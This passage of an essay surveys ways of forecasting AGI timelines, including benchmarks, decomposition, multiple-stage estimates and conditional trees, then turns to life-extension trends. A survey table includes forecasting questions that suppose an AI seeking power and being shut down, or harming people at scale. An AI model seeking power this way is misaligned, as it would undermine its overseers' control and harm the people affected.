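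The third version replaced the grids with games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also involves. Frontier systems scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. Zvi reports that eight months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, and that Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

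AI also improved faster than expected at long tasks. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May. AI has improved much less at long tasks in ordinary work, where Naam's estimates of the horizon were still in minutes.

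Reliability depends greatly on the developer. The AA-Omniscience test measures how often a system guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Around the start of 2026, the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By late October, it had fallen to 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon but only to 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% in the firm's November test. Google's improvement supports Khoja and Hiscott's view that engineering can reduce made-up answers, but a system that rarely guesses can still make mistakes in long projects.

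Continual learning has been the most persistent of these problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which AI systems play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they learned from their earlier games. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also lists confusion, weak initiative, poor awareness of the situation and made-up facts as remaining limits, and expects them to shrink as the trends continue. But it treats continual learning and memory as a possible bottleneck that written notes might not overcome.

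Physical skill is also still on most lists of unsolved problems. It matters a lot for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), but hardly at all for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

The gaps that closed fastest were those with tests a computer could mark, because developers could practise against the tests and see at once whether a change had helped. Practising against a test makes it easy to overestimate how much of the underlying ability an AI has gained. The pattern also suggests that progress will be slow on tasks that take a long time to attempt, since a company can't run a million six-month jobs the way it can run a million puzzles overnight.

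### Are new ideas needed?

Some researchers think closing the remaining gaps will require a different kind of AI. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, argues that an intuitive understanding of the physical world may require more fundamental advances. In late 2025 he was reportedly leaving Meta to start a company that would pursue human-level AI without relying on large language models (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can learn to use their hands from videos, which don't record touch.

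Their arguments are strongest on how much experience AI needs. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that competed with top players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It couldn't learn the game from scratch, so DeepMind first trained it on a large collection of human games. It then needed 60,000 years' worth of practice, vastly more than people need to reach the same level. Developers can make up for slow learning where data are plentiful, or where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers. But in most jobs, a new employee has to learn from a few examples, often with nobody to say immediately what went wrong, and more computing power doesn't supply the missing experience.

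Recent results weaken the sceptics' case about learning within a single task, but it remains strong for learning over months. ARC-AGI puzzles also require a solver to learn a rule from a few examples, and AI now solves nearly all of the second set. After expensive training, a system can apparently learn some new things quickly, as long as the examples remain in its input. The *Earthborne Rangers* results suggest that it still can't build up experience over many attempts.

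Those who disagree point out that general progress has often removed obstacles that looked fundamental. Khoja and Hiscott call such progress "a tide that lifts many boats" and wouldn't be surprised if it soon improved AI's grasp of physics too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that frontier systems gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. It also reports that tests meant to last for years now become too easy within months.

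This record is good evidence against assuming that any particular failure is permanent. It is weaker evidence that existing methods are enough, because new methods overcame some of the obstacles. Khoja and Hiscott themselves count the first reasoning models as a breakthrough, and those models are largely why ARC-AGI scores rose so quickly. So far, the industry has progressed by scaling up what works and finding a substantial new idea every few years. A forecaster who expects this to continue can agree with the sceptics that an idea is missing and still expect it to be found soon.

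Many researchers seem to hold this view. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 respondents to an October 2026 Cybernews poll said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be. About 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have held both views. So in this small sample, some of the people who thought AGI needed a breakthrough did not think it was decades away.

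### Missing problems and shared solutions

Forecasts based on lists of unsolved problems tend to give dates that are too early because the lists leave out problems that nobody has noticed yet. Some problems appear only once an AI is good enough to run into them. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success therefore increases our estimate of what human-level AI involves, so the goal moves away almost as quickly as AI approaches it. Its example is self-driving cars, which improved rapidly. Many people predicted that they would soon be everywhere, but full success kept moving further away.

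An objector in *Comments on AI 2027* thinks this makes the benchmarks-and-gaps method unreliable, since forecasters have repeatedly found new gaps after AI closed the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were usually clearly nowhere near AGI, whereas RE-Bench resembles the job in question. That is a reasonable defence, but it comes with a concession that people once thought solving chess would require general intelligence. A forecaster can add an allowance for unknown problems, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, but there is no good way to calculate its size. The allowance made up 9% of Jurkovic's total and 20% of FutureSearch's.

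A list of unsolved problems can also lead to dates that are too late if the forecaster treats every gap as a separate research programme, because several gaps often have the same cause. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI systems scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text instead of images. Enlarging an ARC-AGI puzzle without changing its logic also made systems much worse at it. These failures looked like weak reasoning, but they seem to have been partly due to poor visual perception.

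One cause may explain the points GPT-5 lost in three of the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored: two for inferring rules, three for visual working memory and six for visual processing. Better vision might recover most of those 11 points, in which case a forecaster who assumed three separate research programmes would expect too long a wait. In the example with five problems, if one discovery would solve three of them, the average wait falls from 23 years to about 18. Solving one problem can also speed up work on the rest, especially when the solution is an AI that writes code.

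Which error is larger probably depends on the target. If the goal is a score on a well-defined test, the designers have already written down most of the problems, and general improvements in AI can solve many of them at once. AI systems solved ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks faster than a forecaster would have expected from a list of separate obstacles. Driving in any city or doing a whole job without supervision involves rare situations that nobody thought to list, so for goals like these I would worry more about dates that are too early.

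## Breaking a distant goal into prerequisite questions

A forecaster can break a distant goal into prerequisite questions, which are about nearer events that the goal requires or that would shift its expected date. For AI that matches people at every task, these might include whether AI can finish month-long research projects by 2028, or whether an hour of its work will soon cost less than an hour of a person's. Such questions can be more useful than a list of unsolved problems, because a forecaster with a list still has to guess how long each problem will take and may wait decades to learn whether the guesses were right.

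People often know more about the parts of a question than about the whole. A chip designer who has no idea when human-level AI will arrive may know a lot about how much cheaper chips can get. Forecasters can also learn from prerequisite questions that resolve in two or three years. If two people give very different dates, their answers about the parts can show whether they disagree about chips, algorithms or politics.

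### Experiments on decomposed estimates

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) give the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies it would sell in a year, but would be fairly sure the number is between 1,000 and 100 million. Decomposition uses this kind of scattered knowledge by estimating the parts of a quantity and then recombining them.

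To test it, they recruited 280 people through a university newspaper. Some estimated a quantity directly, and others estimated several parts that multiply to give the same quantity. The table shows the factor by which the average answer was too high or too low, so 1 means it was exactly right.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
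| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
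| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved the answers for five of the first six quantities, which are all above three million, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

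Decomposition did so badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure about each part as about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded their errors. Errors also grow when they are in the same direction. If the estimates for two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Decomposition therefore works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and an error in one part doesn't make a similar error in the next more likely.

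A date for AGI is hard to estimate directly, but it is less clear that the parts are easier, since "Will somebody invent the missing algorithms?" may be just as hard as the original question. There is also very little direct evidence on whether decomposition helps here, because the experiments tested estimates of quantities, such as numbers of trousers, and not probabilities of events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found essentially no tests of multiplied probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people out. The post estimates that four forecasters could run a small experiment in under six hours by making 70 forecasts and splitting up a random half of them.

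### What makes a prerequisite question useful

Somebody has to be able to judge the answer to each question, which is often harder than it looks. Even how much computing a dollar buys can be hard to determine. Sempere points out that a company such as Inflection might raise a billion dollars from Nvidia and Microsoft and pay the same billion back to them for chips and data centres, which makes the real cost of the computing unclear. Questions about automation can also be hard to judge. A restaurant that designs its menu around machines hasn't exactly automated the old waiters' jobs, because it now offers something different.

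*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, assigns many such cases to a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate. This makes more questions answerable, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgment as well as what will happen.

The answer also has to arrive while people can still use it, and it has to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will do month-long research projects by 2028. If it does, the forecaster thinks AGI by 2040 is 70% likely, and if it doesn't, 20% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2040 is then

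$$0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.2=0.28+0.12=40\%.$$

A "yes" in 2028 would raise the forecast by 30 percentage points, and a "no" would lower it by 20. The answer moves the forecast by 24 points on average, so the question is well worth asking. Forecasters can also use the calculation to check their consistency, because anyone who gives these three numbers and an overall chance of 55% has made a mistake.

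A dramatic event can be much less useful. If an event has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the forecast from 40% to 90%, its absence lowers the forecast only to 39%. The average move is about two points, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing surprising. An event that everyone already expects is also less useful, for the same reason.

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 found examples of both kinds. It asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts stayed at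 about 20%, but the superforecasters rose to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Supposing that AI had beaten people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

The survey's participants also estimated the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained wide even when progress was assumed to be three or ten times faster. With only 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the results suggest that the two groups disagree much more about how fast AI would change the world than about how fast it will improve.

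Forecasters should write down in advance what each answer would imply. The Open Philanthropy list asks when AI will solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and gives the question its lowest rating for importance. Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The question was easy to judge and resolved early, but anyone who hadn't recorded when they would expect AGI with and without such a proof can now call the result decisive or irrelevant, whichever suits them.

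### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks the path to AGI into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. AGI here means AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include large-scale deployment.

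| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
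| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The figure is low partly because the target is demanding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) wouldn't need robots, mass deployment or a price below $25 an hour. Dropping those three steps and keeping the other numbers raises the estimate to about 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect "stunning advancements" in AI before 2043 and consider transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

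The table also helps critics find where they disagree with the forecast, which would be much harder if they had only the final 0.4%. The table's lowest number, the 16% for running costs, depends on an estimate that the brain does $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second. Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Cotra used, was $10^{15}$, at least 100,000 times lower. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate might raise the chance of low running costs to 80%. They might also raise the chance of producing enough chips from 46% to 90%, because the world would need far fewer if each AI needed so little computing power. These two changes raise the final answer from 0.4% to about 4%.

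Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their probabilities is 58%. It would have to be 79% to give a 10% chance of AGI, and 93% to give an even chance.

The last five steps raise a different problem. If cheap AGI is already at work everywhere by 2043, then no war or pandemic has derailed it, and there is no remaining risk of derailment to include in the product. Those steps belong there only if the estimates for the first five assume that no such disaster happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a different order might make more sense in places. Removing all five derailments raises the final probability only to 1.1%, so their conclusion depends mainly on the technical steps.

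### Steps that succeed or fail together

Ten independent steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. But now suppose that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the favourable kind, AI turns out to be easy and each step has a 95% chance. In the unfavourable kind each has a 25% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance on its own, since that is the average of 95% and 25%, but the joint chance is

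$$\frac{0.95^{10}+0.25^{10}}{2}\approx30\%,$$

about fifty times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable world.

Multiplying is still correct in this case if the forecaster uses the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. These probabilities rise because each success is evidence that the world is the favourable kind. The right figures are 60% for the first step, 80% for the second, 90% for the third, 94% for the fourth and about 95% for the rest. People rarely raise their estimates this steeply when they only imagine the earlier successes.

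Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that this is what went wrong with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 75%. Silver's mistake was to expect that a candidate who had unexpectedly passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at the fifth. The original 2% may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people.

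The "multiple-stage fallacy" is listing many stages, multiplying their probabilities and getting a number that is far too small. Arbital attributes it partly to people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give at most a 12% chance to anything with 20 necessary stages. A forecaster can describe almost any ordinary event in 20 stages, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding more.

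Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did use conditional probabilities, and that some of these differ greatly from their unconditional ones. In a world that is close to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of regulation and war, because governments would be alarmed. The same conditions can therefore make some steps more likely and others less likely, so correcting for dependence doesn't always raise the final probability.

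It is harder to tell whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their probabilities for the technical steps enough. Once people had invented the algorithms, made them learn quickly and cut the cost of running them to $25 an hour, they would have an enormous supply of cheap intellectual labour to design robots and factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give those next two steps 60% and 46%. They doubt that AI will speed up hardware progress much, because chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. A reader who expects AI to help greatly with engineering should use much higher figures.

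Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was another target of the criticism, defends multiplying stages in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough, and trusts such estimates less as a result. But listing the steps makes people think about each one, which helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Businesses also routinely multiply stages to estimate what share of potential customers will buy, and Kaufman thinks this works much better than guessing the final share directly.

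The comparison with sales is only partly convincing. A company can measure how many customers get through each stage and correct its figures the following month, but no one has observed many separate attempts to build AGI and counted how many got through each stage. Kaufman's request for more examples on both sides is reasonable, because one famous failure and one disputed estimate can't show how often the method goes wrong.

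### More than one route

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that every step is necessary. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics of new technologies usually show that one design won't work and wrongly conclude that the goal is out of reach, when only one design has to work. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their machine would never fly like a bird, but it didn't need to. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing material for a bomb at the same time, so that the failure of one wouldn't stop the project.

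In Gwern's terms, a goal is conjunctive if it needs every one of its parts and disjunctive if any of several methods will do. Most goals are a mixture. Suppose a technology needs a new material, which has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and one of two manufacturing methods, with chances of 30% and 40%. If all three are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.6\times(1-0.7\times0.6)\approx35\%.$$

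A forecaster who considers only the more promising method gets 24%.

An argument from necessary steps can be valid if a law of physics rules out every design, or if the goal has a bottleneck that nobody knows a way around. Gwern compares two ways of producing heavily optimised human genomes. One is to breed selected embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure for this will work. The other is to synthesise the genome, for which there are many competing chemical methods. Gwern expects synthesis to win, even though embryo selection has a head start, because researchers who get stuck on one synthesis method can switch to another.

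It can be hard to agree on whether a step is necessary, as with cryonics. Gwern gives a chain of probabilities for cryonics as an example of an invalid argument because some of its steps can fail without ruling out success. A person may die outside a hospital and still be preserved in time, or a bankrupt cryonics company may hand its patients to someone else. Kaufman sees only one main path, scanning the preserved brain and running it on a computer. Kaufman puts the chance of physical revival below 0.1%, so on that view leaving out the alternatives hardly matters.

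Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had read Gwern's essay and tried to choose steps broad enough to cover every route. Their step "suitable algorithms", for example, doesn't assume neural networks. But they argue at length that AGI by 2043 would have to run on ordinary transistors from expensive factories. They compare technology to a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. An explorer who finds every known path blocked can't conclude that there is no way through, but a path that looks clear may be blocked further on. Their main example is self-driving cars. They collected 31 predictions about them, dating back to 1940, of which 27 had proved too early and four were still undecided.

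Adding routes can mislead a forecaster just as adding steps can, because the routes may share an obstacle. Five research programmes that all need the same unknown idea, for example, are closer to one route than to five. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works. If a shared obstacle instead gives each route a 39% chance in half of possible worlds and a 1% chance in the other half, each still averages 20%, but the chance that at least one works falls to 48%.

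### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a procedure for finding good prerequisite questions instead of leaving them to whoever writes the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The same procedure would also work for timing questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

The Institute's staff interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially, usually at successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. These answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and gives the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions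 with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and a shorter list went into a slower survey that also included 11 experts.

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty each one would be expected to remove. Uncertainty about an event with probability $x$ is

$$H(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x),$$

which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the forecaster is sure. If a question has a chance $q$ of a "yes", and the forecast is $p$ now, $p_1$ after a "yes" and $p_0$ after a "no", the share of uncertainty it removes is

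$$1-\frac{q\,H(p_1)+(1-q)\,H(p_0)}{H(p)}.$$

The earlier question about month-long research projects would score 19%. The dramatic event with a 2% chance would score less than 2%. These are some of the averages from the survey:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
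| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and reliably safe | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet before 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The last two are popular questions from forecasting platforms. For superforecasters, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions for the same period, a statistically significant difference. For questions that resolve later, the interview questions were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

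This comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues picked many of them because the same superforecasters had scored them highly in the quick round, but picked the platform questions for their popularity. The experts didn't rate most of the platform questions, and they found the one about parity with human intelligence more informative than most of the interview questions they saw. People also choose platform questions because the events matter in themselves, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better.

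The ranking of individual questions is even less certain, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers produce a score of 25%, which raised the superforecasters' average for the question from about 0.5% to 3.6%.

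Early questions were much less informative to the experts than late ones. Questions for 2030 reduced their uncertainty by an average of 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for questions for 2050 to 2070. For superforecasters, there was almost no difference between early and late questions. If the experts' pattern is general, the questions that resolve soon enough to help forecasters are often the least informative about the final outcome, so a planner will need many of them.

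Several early answers together can still matter. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. They predicted that if all four bad events happened, they would consider extinction nearly 11 times as likely as they did then, and if none happened, about a third as likely. They may react differently to the real events, which McCaslin and colleagues plan to check when the first questions resolve in 2030.

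The method also takes a lot of work, mainly because of the interviews and question-writing. Other forecasters can reuse the results with less effort. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the chance of extinction given each possible answer. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's tree and adding one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one.

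### Question clusters and indices

One measurable question often captures only part of what a forecaster cares about. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, addressed this in its report *Future Indices*. According to Sempere, CSET asks several overlapping questions about the same vague concept and combines the answers into an index.

A cluster of questions about progress toward automated AI research could draw on the Open Philanthropy list. The list includes whether a leading company will use an AI-invented learning algorithm in a very large training run by 2029, whether such algorithms will be standard at top companies by 2035, and when AI will first propose an experiment to generate data for its own training. A company might do any one of these things as a publicity stunt, but if all of them happened early, it would be hard to deny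 that AI was taking over a good part of the research.

An index takes more work to produce, and Sempere notes that forecasters can find a set of nearly identical questions dull. Choosing the weights also requires judgment. If four of the five questions in a cluster are about coding, an average will mostly measure coding, whatever the index is called. Some concepts, such as AI "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous even with an index.

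### Technology trees and roadmaps

A technology tree maps which technologies depend on which others. If a goal needs two technologies, it can't be reached until both exist, but if either is enough, it can be reached once the first one exists. To draw the tree, the forecaster has to decide which case applies at every branch.

Whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain into a computer, suits this approach because people can name much of what it requires. Researchers need to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working model, and have enough computing power to run it. LessWrong's overview of technological forecasting mentions that Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a roadmap for brain emulation, has calculated timelines from these prerequisites. A forecaster can give each prerequisite a probability distribution over dates, then run a simulation that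 draws a date for each and takes the latest as the date when all of them are met.

Such a calculation can leave out a prerequisite, as efforts to simulate the nematode *C. elegans* show. Biologists have mapped all 302 of its neurons and the connections between them, and computers are easily powerful enough to simulate so few cells. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, leaders of the OpenWorm project expected a working simulation by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but by 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. Mapping the connections had looked like the hard part, but it wasn't enough. Anyone who had treated the map as the last obstacle would have forecast worm emulation far too early, and probably human emulation too.

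Most forecasts for more exotic technologies don't break the goal into a tree of prerequisite questions. In Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Denain and Ho observe that people often predict near-light-speed spacecraft, or a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around a star), within a few years of AI automating AI research. These people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies are to build.

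Denain and Ho propose that researchers define one technology precisely, state what they assume about AI, and estimate how long that AI would need to develop it. They might assume a billion AI workers, each as good as a top human expert, who control a certain number of robots. They can then vary these assumptions and see whether the estimate changes. If making the workers a hundred times faster barely shortens the estimate, the obstacle is probably physical, such as the time it takes to run experiments or build factories.

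They know of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. Such an exercise is useful even though superintelligent AI might find better designs that nobody can foresee. If expert-level AI could build something in three years, smarter AI in the same numbers could presumably do it at least as fast, so the estimate is an upper limit on the time needed.

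The best historical argument for such work is that it has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel but gunpowder couldn't. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communications satellites about 19 years before one was possible. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that a full list would include many failures.

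Even the successes didn't predict a date. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed what a rocket had to do, but not when a government would pay for one. Denain and Ho's method partly fills this gap by assuming that the workers are already available. It estimates how long a technology would take once AI reaches a stated level, so the forecaster still has to add that time to an uncertain date for the AI itself. If the median date for that AI is 2035 and the technology would take another ten years, 2045 is a reasonable rough estimate, but only if the ten years include time for steps that nobody has thought of yet.

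## Radical life extension as a second case

Forecasters can apply most of the same methods to radical life extension, which means lengthening healthy human life well beyond the longest lifespans now observed. They have a much longer record than for AI, since figures for the highest life expectancy go back to the 1840s. But researchers may need decades to learn whether a treatment for ageing lengthens lives, while they can find out within days what a new AI system can do.

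### What counts as living longer

Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, holds the record for the longest verified lifespan. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026 (Super Age, 2026), so nobody can break the record before early 2032.

Demographers calculate life expectancy in two ways. Period life expectancy, the usual figure in the news, is how long people would live on average if this year's death rates at every age never changed. Cohort life expectancy is the average age that people born in a particular year reach. It is higher than period life expectancy when death rates are falling, because people benefit from later improvements as they get older.

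Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical improvement at which people's expected time left no longer shrinks as they age. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey explained the idea through death rates in *Escape Velocity* (2004). At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine also cut the death rate at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk of death would stop rising as they aged.

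Suppose that the death rate at age $x$ in year $t$ is

$$Ae^{bx-ct}=Ae^{b\left(x-\frac{c}{b}t\right)},$$

where $b$ is the rate at which risk rises with age and $c$ is the rate at which medicine reduces it. The right-hand side shows that people reach any given level of risk $c/b$ years later with each calendar year. With $b=10\%$ and $c=2.5\%$, the delay is a quarter of a year. Escape velocity requires $c$ to equal $b$.

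If the improvement continues at exactly that speed, people's risk of death stays where it was when the improvement began, so how long they live depends heavily on their age at the time. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, used Swiss death rates to calculate the effect of constant risk. Half of the people with a 30-year-old's risk would live at least another 1,759 years, but half of those with a 110-year-old's risk would die within about a year. This is why de Grey could argue that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5–10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

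Someone could break Calment's record without any new medicine, because more people reach 110. Escape velocity could arrive while the average person still dies at 90. Some people also use the term for something else. *How likely is it that longevity escape velocity (LEV) will be achieved*, for example, is about whether treatments will make adults biologically younger, so that most 65-year-olds in 2050 are healthier than they were at 50.

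### A quarter of a year per year

In *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel looked only at the country with the highest life expectancy in each year. For women, this was New Zealand until 1950, then Norway, then Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*. The record had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly predicted ceilings, and the record passed them within five years on average, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. One ceiling, published in 1928, was just under 65 years, which women's life expectancy in New Zealand had already exceeded.

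This trend is impressive, but it doesn't lead to radical life extension soon. Japanese women now have a life expectancy of about 87. If that rises by a quarter of a year per year, period life expectancy would take 52 years to reach 100 and 132 years to reach 120, in about 2158. Someone who died at 120 that year would have been born in 2038, so the same trend looks much better for a child born soon. Life expectancy would never reach escape velocity at that rate, because escape velocity requires gains four times as fast.

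The record has also fallen behind the trend. In a 2004 article, *In Methuselah's Mould*, Vaupel put Japanese women's life expectancy at 85 and thought it could reach 100 in six decades. At that pace it would now be above 90. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel, argued that the long straight line hid changes of pace, with faster progress when countries were defeating infectious diseases than when they were reducing deaths from heart disease.

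In 1990, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow. In 2024, he and his colleagues examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy and found that gains had shrunk considerably since 1990. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) reports that they concluded radical life extension is implausible this century. Olshansky told Scientific American, in *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, that treating the diseases of old age is like playing Whac-a-Mole, since people who survive one soon get another.

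Period life expectancy can mislead, because an epidemic or a war lowers it for a few years without much affecting how long most people live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, the highest life expectancy among these countries rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for those born from 1939 to 2000, and no cohort's forecast life expectancy reached 100.

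In Switzerland, which often had the highest life expectancy, over half of this slowdown came from deaths before age five. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, compared with only a few for an 85-year-old, so life expectancy rose quickly when there were many child deaths to prevent. Few children in rich countries die now. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the predicted improvement at every age, Swiss gains rose only from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the old pace.

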